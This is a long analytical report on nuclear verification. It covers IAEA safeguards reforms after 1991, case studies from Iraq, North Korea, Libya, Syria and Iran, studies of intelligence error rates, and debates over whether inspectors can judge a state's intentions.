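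Evasion can still be a sign of guilt. In the spring and summer of 1991, Iraq burned papers and moved equipment to conceal a real programme, and inspectors were right to chase the trucks. But to tell whether a state was hiding weapons or only its history, inspectors needed evidence they would rarely find if there were no weapons, such as newly made chemical agent or recent purchases that made sense only for a weapons programme. The tubes would have been such evidence if they had been for centrifuges. A refusal to open a palace was much weaker evidence, because Saddam had reasons to refuse whether or not there were weapons inside.

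## Did the reforms after 1991 reduce either error?

The IAEA and its member states changed safeguards after 1991 mainly to avoid missing another secret programme like Iraq's. Inspectors gained new ways to find what a state had not declared, and some of these helped expose a false declaration by North Korea in 1992. But spies, defectors or confessions revealed most of the big secret programmes discovered later. There is less evidence on false accusations. An inspection cleared one suspect site in 1999. Around 1960, long before these reforms, American analysts sharply cut their false alarms without missing more weapons programmes.

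### Looking for what a state leaves out

In the autumn of 1991 Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA before he led UNMOVIC, enlarged the agency's safeguards advisory group from 14 members to 20 and asked it how to make safeguards more effective and efficient. The group reported in April 1993, and in December the Board of Governors approved a plan to work out the technical, legal and financial details. The IAEA named the plan Programme 93+2 because the work was to take two years and finish in time for the spring 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT. The work overran, and the Board did not approve its main product, the model Additional Protocol, until May 1997.

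Rich Hooper, who had inspected Iraq, managed the programme. In the interviews PNNL published, he says the agency learned from its experience in Iraq to look for undeclared work at sites it already visited, such as Tuwaitha, to pay attention to the equipment a state was buying, and to talk to the people involved.

Some changes needed no new treaty. In 1992 the Board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, whereas the old rule required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It also confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites.

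Environmental sampling let inspectors learn what had gone on in a room, in addition to counting what the operator showed them. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface such as a ventilation duct, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The laboratory can then measure the isotopes in a single particle. A particle with 60% uranium-235, for example, must have come from enriched material. Cleaning a building well enough to defeat this test is very hard, as South Africa's officials had concluded.

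But inspectors usually have to get into the building before they can take a swipe. A particle also doesn't show who brought it there. Second-hand equipment can carry traces from its previous owner, as some of Iran's imported centrifuge parts did, so a swipe can lead to a false accusation if nobody checks where the equipment came from.

The IAEA also began to use intelligence from governments, which it could not officially do when Iraq was buying centrifuge parts in the 1980s. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, points out that when governments keep their sources secret, the accused state can dismiss the evidence as the work of its enemies. The intelligence can also be wrong. The IAEA handled the Niger documents well in 2003 because it could examine copies itself.

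### What the Additional Protocol allows

Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol has to declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment, including centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection, and can take swipe samples. In 1988 these rules would have let them into the physics building at Tuwaitha.

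Away from nuclear sites, inspectors have much weaker rights than they had in Iraq after 1991. Under the Protocol, they can generally visit a declared location outside a nuclear site only to resolve a question. They can ask to take environmental samples at a location the state has not declared, but if the state says it cannot let them in, it may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the question. The agency may not check the new information "mechanistically or systematically". A state can also cover up commercial or military secrets during a visit.

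The Protocol gives inspectors no right to interview scientists, although Hooper counts access to people among the major lessons of Iraq. The rules differ because the Security Council imposed its terms on a country that had just lost a war, whereas states join the Protocol voluntarily and even honest ones have secrets to protect.

The IAEA has used the new access sparingly. Roberts reports that in 2010 it made 1,750 inspections and only 142 visits under the Protocol. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew about fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors spent in the field stayed roughly constant.

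### The "broader conclusion" and planning for whole states

For a state without a Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with one, it may eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material did, which it calls the "broader conclusion". Accepting the Protocol does not automatically lead to that conclusion. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force during 2024, and 137 of them also had Protocols, but the agency reached the broader conclusion for only 75. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) also gives 75 for 2025, with evaluation continuing for another 63.

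A state that earns the agency's trust gets fewer routine inspections. Roberts compares this to preferred-traveller status at an airport, and warns that a state could accept the Protocol, win that trust and then divert material while inspectors came less often. Nobody has caught a state doing this. It would be risky because the state would first have to open many more of its buildings, but it is possible for a state that starts cheating only afterwards.

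The agency's inspectors used to apply the same checklist to every plant of a given type, whichever country it was in. Under the state-level approach, analysts work out how a particular state could most quickly obtain weapons material and concentrate inspections on that route. From about 2012, Russia and some other members objected that the agency might treat states unequally for political reasons.

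That objection has some force. Roberts notes that countries with small or inexperienced bureaucracies may file incomplete reports without meaning to deceive anyone. An analyst who treats every gap in a report as a warning would suspect poor countries more often than rich ones.

Collecting more information also gives an honest state more chances to look suspicious. If it faces 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. At the 5% rate that Roberts says the IAEA accepts, it is over 99%. A false alarm only starts an inquiry, but the inquiry takes inspectors' time and annoys a government that has done nothing wrong.

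### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and swabbed surfaces at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang.

Inspectors could date the samples because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was last separated. The results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium, more waste, or both somewhere else.

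American satellite pictures showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

Roberts finds that, of four states with illicit nuclear work (Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya), the IAEA itself detected the violation only in North Korea. He credits additional legal authority for that detection, but the Additional Protocol came five years later. The inspectors were making the ordinary checks that follow a first declaration, using better laboratory methods and photographs from a government.

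The measurements showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb or two. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select and mark fuel rods, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the country could have made.

### Libya and Syria

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had been buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a smuggling network. The best account of who knew what is by the political scientist Cullen Nutt, whose work Bakich (2019) reviews in *Article Review 119*. The CIA and Britain's MI6 had been watching Khan's network since at least 1996 and had recruited sources who knew about it. In October 2003 the ship they had been looking for was seized on its way to Tripoli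 with centrifuge parts aboard. Israeli intelligence knew nothing of an active programme until the announcement.

The IAEA had missed Libya's centrifuge program too, although Libya had a safeguards agreement. ElBaradei conceded that no verification system could detect small, easily concealed items. Libya had no Additional Protocol in force. A Protocol would have required it to declare more, but Libya could still have left out the centrifuges, and inspectors would still have needed somebody to tell them where to look.

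Around 2000, Syria and North Korea arranged to build a reactor at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The CIA watched the building go up but did not conclude that it was a reactor. In the spring of 2007, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, gave the CIA photographs taken inside the building, and Israel bombed the reactor that September.

Syria said the building had been an ordinary military site, and cleared away the ruins. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. In 2011 the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, according to L'Orient Today, and its Board found Syria in breach of its obligations. But inspectors could not settle the question without Syria's help, which they did not get for another 13 years.

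In 2024, Bashar al-Assad's last year in power, Syria allowed the IAEA to sample three related sites. Samples from one contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA, disclosing nuclear material and inviting inspectors in. The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and confirmed that Al Kibar had been a graphite-moderated reactor. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, described the reactor as nearly complete and capable of producing material for weapons.

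Sampling therefore helped the agency reach the right answer by 2011, four years after the bombing, though the answer became certain only after a change of government. Sampling would have been most useful before the bombing, but inspectors had no reason then to visit a remote building with no known link to any declared site.

Nutt thinks each intelligence service was reacting to its own last mistake. An agency that has recently missed a threat looks harder and accepts weaker proof, while one that has recently raised a false alarm demands stronger proof. The CIA pursued Libya urgently after failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Israel pursued Syria urgently after missing Libya's nuclear programme. The CIA, by then embarrassed by its false alarm over Iraq, was slow to recognise the Syrian reactor although it had much the same information as the Israelis. Even after seeing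 the photographs, American officials had only "low confidence" that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme.

If Nutt is right, the lessons agencies draw from one error can make the opposite error more likely. Bakich finds the argument plausible but notes an exception. If it always held, American analysts after September 2001 would also have been too ready to believe that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, and they mostly weren't. The evidence covers only two agencies and two countries. The Americans' low confidence was also partly justified, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

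### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. Officials suspected it was a secret reactor or reprocessing plant, which would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production. North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million to allow a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans visit the site, at about the time the United States promised more food aid.

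A State Department team visited that May and found unfinished, largely empty tunnels. The United States concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. The layout mattered because North Korea had had months to remove equipment but could hardly have changed the shape of the tunnels in that time. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

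An inspection corrected this false alarm before it did much harm, but the IAEA's reforms had little to do with that. Washington negotiated the visit itself, and a clean result suited it because officials wanted to preserve the 1994 agreement. By contrast, when the IAEA reported clean results in Iraq in early 2003, Washington was preparing for war.

The visit resolved only the question about Kumchang-ri. At about the same time, North Korea was apparently getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Inspectors can be right to clear a country of one suspected violation while it is committing another.

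### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme.

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that explanation plausible. The dispute lasted until after the Soviet collapse, when Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

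Western governments had suspected a violation for years but badly underestimated the size of the programme. They learned how large it was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989.

The same treaty also led to an accusation that was probably false. In 1981 the United States said that the Soviet Union was supplying fungal toxins for use in Southeast Asia, where refugees described a "yellow rain". Scientists later identified most of the yellow spots as bee droppings.

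Inspectors might not have prevented either error, since the fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. But the American and British teams that visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 left convinced that the programme was offensive, even though their hosts had had time to prepare. Pasechnik had already told the teams what to ask.

### Counting past mistakes

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often each error happens. Several researchers have counted the errors more systematically, and their results seem at first to conflict.

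The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined US estimates of nuclear programmes in 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It attributes this mainly to the influence of existing policy. Montgomery put the overestimates at nine of the 16, according to Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010).

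All 16 countries were thought to have pursued nuclear weapons, so an "overestimate" usually means analysts thought a real programme was further along than it was. A country that never had a programme could not be in the sample, however often analysts accused it. The study therefore provides evidence about exaggerated progress, but not about how often the United States suspects innocent states.

Later evidence has also cast doubt on some of the coding. Montgomery counted North Korea as an overestimate, and in 2010 he doubted American warnings that it was enriching uranium. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant showed that the programme was real, though not that the warnings of 2002 had its scale right.

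Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. He reports that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the two German services were wrong about half the time. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

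This is almost the reverse of Montgomery's result, most likely because the two studies counted different things. Montgomery gave each country one overall verdict, whereas Bollfrass's percentages are for individual estimates, most of them correct. Neither study's figures can simply replace the other's, because a few exaggerated reports could lead Montgomery to class a country as overestimated but barely change Bollfrass's percentages.

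*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) contains the most useful count for comparing the two errors. It covers 199 testable US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Miller scored an assessment as correct if it put the odds of an event above 50% and the event happened within the stated period, or put the odds below 50% and it didn't. About 78% were correct. He left out another 54 assessments because words like "might" made them impossible to score.

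The percentages in the study's online appendix make it possible to work out both error rates:

| | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, as a share of assessments where the country was not seeking weapons | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Misses, as a share of assessments where it was | 4 of 18 (22%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

False alarms fell by about 90%, and the miss rate hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that an agency can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Miller thinks analysts learned from their early failures. He considers other explanations, including new spy satellites, but the satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. An estimate from 1974 was 89% correct, so the improvement seems to have lasted.

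However, many of the early false alarms concerned allies such as West Germany, Japan and Canada. These were fairly open countries whose governments talked to Washington, so learning to assess them was easier than learning to assess Saddam's Iraq. The 199 assessments are also not independent, since West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of them.

Together these studies show that analysts are often right and that Iraq in 2003 was not typical. Only Bollfrass looks at other countries' services, so the evidence is still mostly about American estimates. His low rating of the Germans fits the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, which describes how West German intelligence still had no proof in 1985 that Israel had nuclear weapons. All the counts also depend on what historians now know. If a country hid a programme, later dropped it and was never found out, an analyst who missed it would be counted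 as correct.

None of the sources compares error rates before and after the reforms. The closest evidence is Bollfrass's finding that intelligence estimates tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. He suggests that inspectors make secret work harder to conceal even when they only check declared plants. That is plausible, but states that accept strict inspections may be easier to assess for other reasons.

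### Is accepting the Protocol a sign of good intentions?

Supporters of the Additional Protocol argue that accepting it is the strongest signal a state can give that it does not want nuclear weapons. Acceptance is informative only if it burdens a cheat more than an honest state. Both face extra paperwork, more visits and some risk to their commercial secrets, but a cheat also risks inspectors entering a building where it is hiding something, or another country's export records contradicting its declaration.

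Accepting the Protocol would have added much more risk of exposure for Iraq, which ran its early enrichment work next door to buildings the IAEA inspected, than for Syria, whose reactor stood alone in the desert. Acceptance is therefore better evidence against secret work near inspected buildings than against secret work at an isolated site. It also stops being evidence if the state stops applying the Protocol, as Iran did.

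South Korea is the best example of the Protocol exposing undeclared nuclear work. In 2004, while making its first declarations under the Protocol, it revealed that scientists had secretly enriched small amounts of uranium as recently as 2000, and that other unreported experiments went back to 1979. The government said the scientists had acted without telling senior officials. The IAEA's Board expressed "serious concern" but did not refer the case to the Security Council. Unlike Iraq in the 1990s, South Korea could correct its record without severe penalties. The Board's leniency probably made it easier for other states to do the same.

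A state's refusal to adopt the Protocol is harder to interpret. Brazil has long declined it because it wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and because it already has a joint inspectorate with Argentina, which has not adopted the Protocol either. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil also said it would accept no further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt objects to taking on more obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT.

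Bollfrass found that intelligence analysts learned a good deal from the restrictions governments refused, because the refusals were clues to the options those governments wanted to keep. But a state may want to keep an option without planning to use it, and most states without a Protocol have little nuclear industry. In 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Even if two of them had secret weapons programmes and no state with a Protocol did, the chance that a state picked at random from the 45 had one would be only about 4%.

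An analyst can learn more from a particular state's reasons, but perhaps not much more. Egypt, for example, could make the same complaint about Israel whether or not it had anything to hide.

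## Can inspectors judge the purpose of a permitted activity?

A state may lawfully enrich uranium. Inspectors can measure the enriched uranium, but they can at best infer what the government wants it for from other evidence, and specialists disagree about whether they should try. Iran is the main test case. More than twenty years of inspections and spying have produced strong evidence that Iran broke its safeguards agreement and once worked on nuclear weapons, but nobody has published proof that its leaders decided to build one.

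### Acton's argument against judging motives

In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009), the physicist James Acton argued against trying to judge the purpose of a permitted activity. He argued that the IAEA gives weight to a state's intentions even though its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. As a result, governments debating how to respond to a violation end up in disputes about ambiguous activities that no evidence can settle. Those governments become less likely to act firmly, and states lose some of their reason to take the rules seriously.

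Acton had first made the argument in a 2007 Arms Control Wonk blog post, *Two cheers for the NIE*, written just after US intelligence agencies published a new estimate on Iran. He wanted to separate the question of whether a state had broken its agreement from why it had done so. The IAEA's legal task is to decide whether a state has complied, he wrote, and asking it about motives makes its work more political than it needs to be. His main reason was that governments will hardly ever act if they wait for proof that a state intends to build a bomb. Proving a violation is hard but fairly objective, whereas a motive may exist only in the minds of a few leaders.

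He proposed that the violation itself should trigger a response. If a state built a centrifuge hall without telling the IAEA, inspectors would need to show only that the hall exists and that the state had a duty to declare it. The state would be in breach even if its government truthfully replied that it wanted reactor fuel.

Acton did not want to treat every violator as a pariah. He hoped Iran would admit to its past weapons work and let inspectors confirm that it had stopped.

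Acton showed in *Iran, the IAEA and Intentions* (2008) that the IAEA was inconsistent about judging purpose. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iran's undeclared work was related to a weapons programme, which is a statement about purpose. In early 2008 the agency closed its inquiry into Iran's experiments with polonium-210, which can help to start the chain reaction in a bomb but can also power small batteries. The agency had reported Iran's reasons for doing the experiments, but it concluded only that Iran's account of their content and scale matched what inspectors had found. Acton thought it confusing to discuss motives at length and then leave them out of the conclusion.

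### Rules about conduct

The idea of banning an activity regardless of its purpose is older than the NPT. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed that only an international authority should mine uranium or build reactors and separation plants. Any national uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever the government wanted it for. Acton quotes the report's reasoning in *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009): "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal."

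The NPT gave up much of this advantage by letting members enrich uranium. A rule about conduct can still catch a state that hides a plant, but not one that declares everything, builds up a large stock in front of the inspectors and then leaves the treaty. To close that gap, governments have to limit the activity itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this for a time by capping enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. Inspectors could check both limits without knowing what Iran wanted. Someone dividing up future resources might similarly limit how claimants use them instead of testing the claimants' values.

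Consistent enforcement has been difficult even for the simpler rule that states must declare their material. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) compares the cases of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, which had all failed to report nuclear material or activities and came before the IAEA's Board of Governors between 2003 and 2005. The Board formally found Iran and Libya in non-compliance, but not South Korea or Egypt. Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, thinks the Board was lenient towards South Korea partly for political reasons. Iran later exploited the inconsistency to argue that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council.

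Goldschmidt proposes a remedy close to Acton's. If the IAEA's head sends the Board a special report about one state, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly says otherwise. A strict finding does not have to lead to a harsh penalty. Libya had admitted to a weapons programme and was cooperating, so the Board reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's decision to disarm.

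### Prohibitions that depend on purpose

Under some treaties, whether an activity is a violation depends on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test for microbes and toxins. Chlorine has been used to kill soldiers, but it also disinfects drinking water, and a vaccine maker may have to grow the germ its vaccine protects against. Banning the substances outright would stop these peaceful uses, and a fixed list of weapons would miss new ones.

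The reference to types and quantities makes purpose easier to check. An inspector who finds 200 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a factory that could use only two has good evidence of a banned purpose without knowing what the manager was thinking. The test works less well for biological weapons, because a small sample can grow into a large stock in days.

Article II of the NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons to manufacture them. Christopher Ford (2010), a former State Department official under President George W. Bush, argues in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* that the article also requires a judgement about purpose. He notes that when the US Senate considered the treaty, the administration of the time said that facts showing an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Without this test, a state could build everything it needed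 while inspectors watched, and break Article II only when it started on the weapon itself. A conduct rule leaves the same gap when enrichment is legal, and Ford is right that the gap is serious.

Another objection is that a rule that ignores motive treats a careless state like a determined one. Acton himself wrote in *NAF Talk on Iran* (2008) that a secret centrifuge plant is clearly worse than a laboratory experiment on a couple of used fuel pellets, but that it is hard to rank violations consistently without considering intent.

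He later offered a partial answer in *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), which proposed that any future non-compliance with safeguards should count as a breach of Article III, which obliges states to accept them. Governments would also assume that the most serious deliberate cases broke Article II. This would remove the need to prove that the state wanted a bomb, but someone would still have to judge whether the breach was deliberate. That is also a judgement about a state of mind, but an easier one, because forged papers and false walls are hard to explain as carelessness. The proposal would also increase the risk of false accusation for a state that deliberately hides something for another reason, as Iraq did after it had disarmed.

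Strict rules may also tempt governments to dispute the facts. Ford describes American laws of the 1990s that required sanctions on countries that sold certain missiles. US intelligence learned that containers for Chinese M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan. According to Ford, the Clinton administration apparently decided this did not count because nobody could prove the containers held missiles. Clinton said in 1998 that automatic sanctions put great pressure on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". Ford tells the story to criticise Clinton, but it is also a problem for Acton's tripwire.

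### Inferring purpose from a pattern

In a 2005 report on treaty compliance, the State Department published a list of warning signs that a civil nuclear programme might have a military purpose. Ford helpfully reproduces it. All of the signs can also appear when there is no current weapons programme:

| Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Undeclared nuclear facilities | The state fears sabotage or air strikes |
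| Purchases through front companies or with false papers | Sanctions block open purchases |
| More security than a civil plant needs | Enemies have attacked such plants before |
| Repeated deception of inspectors | The state is hiding work it has since stopped |
| A programme that makes little economic sense | National prestige, or old plans that nobody revised |

Military involvement is another possible sign of a weapons purpose. Goldschmidt considers a failure to declare nuclear material more worrying if the military took part or the work had a plausible military use. But a threatened government may put soldiers in charge of a civil plant to protect it. As with the blocked inspections in Iraq, several signs are little better evidence than one if they share an innocent cause, such as fear of air raids.

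The best evidence of a weapons purpose is work that has little other use, such as calculating how a uranium core behaves when explosives compress it. Detonators are more ambiguous. In 2015 the IAEA judged that some Iranian detonators had features relevant to a nuclear weapon, but acknowledged that such detonators also had civil and conventional military uses.

Judgements based on a pattern can depend on who makes them. In 2005 the Bush administration found that Iran had violated Article II. In 2010 the Obama administration made no finding that Iran was currently violating it, and cut the report's explanation of the article from 639 words to 162. Ford thinks it did so to avoid accusing Iran, although more evidence of weapons work was public by then. The newer intelligence estimate may also explain the change. These different conclusions about much the same programme support Acton's claim that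 arguments about purpose are hard to settle.

### Iran's weapons work before and after 2003

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear experiments for years. Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop called Kalaye. According to Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, it tried to hide some of the tests by claiming that the uranium had evaporated through leaky valves.

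The IAEA gave its Board a damning report on Iran in November 2003, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. According to Goldschmidt, the Board held back in 2003 mainly because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and Iran understood that, in return, they would not seek a referral. Acton's theory doesn't explain this part of the delay very well, because the three governments were holding off on enforcement in exchange for Iran's restraint, whatever they thought of its motives.

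In December 2007 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 for at least several years. According to Common Dreams' *US Intelligence Review Directly Contradicts Bush's Line On Iran* (2007), they also said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a great victory. Ford objects that a footnote limited the halt to work on the weapon itself. Iran could have stopped designing a bomb while still enriching uranium for one.

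The IAEA finished its own inquiry in December 2015. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some of the work had continued afterwards, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It also concluded that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills.

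So inspectors can learn something about purpose when the work is specific to weapons. Acton's claim that they cannot assess intentions is too strong if it means they can learn nothing about them. But the inquiry took more than a decade and relied partly on intelligence from governments. The agency also described what the work was useful for, but did not say what Iran's leaders had planned to do with the results.

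### Capability, an open option and a decision to build

Being able to build a bomb, wanting to keep that option open, and deciding to build one are three separate things. By early 2025, the evidence for each was very different in Iran's case, though people often treat them as one when they talk about its "nuclear ambitions".

Iran's capability had grown considerably after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits. From 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% usually used in weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency last estimated this stock at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would still have had to enrich it further,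 turn it into metal and build a working device.

There was also good evidence that Iran wanted to keep open the option of building a weapon. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, and Iran had no obvious civil need for so much highly enriched uranium. A US assessment quoted in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* found that, as of September 2024, Iran was not building a weapon but was doing things that put it in a better position to produce one if it chose. Iran may also have wanted to trade the uranium for an end to sanctions.

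Jewish Insider reports that in March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing such weapons more openly. Her statements are consistent, because a state can acquire the means to build a weapon without having decided to build one.

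A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the stock could not establish Iran's purpose. Suppose an analyst starts by giving equal odds to three possibilities: Iran wants only civil nuclear energy, it wants the option of a bomb, or it has decided to build one. The analyst thinks a purely civil programme would have a 5% chance of producing such a stock, compared with 80% under either of the other possibilities. After learning of the stock, the analyst should lower the probability of a purely civil programme from 33% to 3% and raise each of the others to about 48%. The stock is strong evidence against a purely civil programme, but it does not help the analyst tell whether Iran wants the option of a bomb or has decided to build one.

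Khamenei may also have been undecided, in which case even an agent in his office could not have learned what he would eventually do.

### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, the first such finding on Iran since 2005. The Board based this on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The finding concerned Iran's conduct, as Acton had recommended, so the Board did not have to decide whether Iran wanted a bomb.

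Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, so the visit never happened, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

Israeli officials had argued that Iran was advancing towards nuclear weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the campaign that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build them. These statements can both be true, since a country can come closer to a weapon by enriching more uranium without starting to build one. If Israel meant that Iran had decided to build a bomb, the public evidence doesn't establish that, but it doesn't rule it out either, because inspectors could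 have missed a small team working on a weapon at an undeclared site. Nobody has shown that the American assessment missed a violation or that the Israeli one was a false accusation.

### War and a new leader

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Ali Khamenei was killed, and his son Mojtaba, whom an Israeli strike had wounded, succeeded him.

In her prepared remarks of 18 March, published as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Gabbard said that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. US agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapons programme. Asianet Newsable points out that this was hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's repeated claim that Iran had been dangerously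 close to a weapon, and that Gabbard did not at first repeat the finding aloud at the hearing. Inspectors could not confirm that the programme had been obliterated, because they had seen none of the bombed plants and did not know the state of the new one at Isfahan.

By July the American view of Iran's intentions had changed. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence believed Khamenei, the new leader, was much more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been. He reportedly wanted a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile. But most of the intelligence on his views dated from before the war, and he had not spoken in public since he was wounded. Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026) reports that US officials also believed Iran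 had not truly restarted its nuclear programme.

A leader may want a weapon without having decided to build one, and old conversations are weak evidence of what he wants after a war. The change also shows that judgements about intention can go out of date quickly. An analyst's view of the father's caution could have been entirely right in March 2025 and a poor guide to Iranian policy a year later.

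Iran was moving centrifuges into a fortified underground site that Americans call Pickaxe Mountain. Some US officials thought it was trying to keep the equipment out of reach of American strikes. A government might make this move because it planned to build a bomb or because it only wanted some centrifuges to survive the next raid.

### No access by late 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but that Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. Both sides soon violated the agreement, and the war was still going on in September, when Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) described American fears that it could escalate.

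That month Iran dismissed routine inspections under continuing attack as "materially impracticable", in the words of *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that many saw the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

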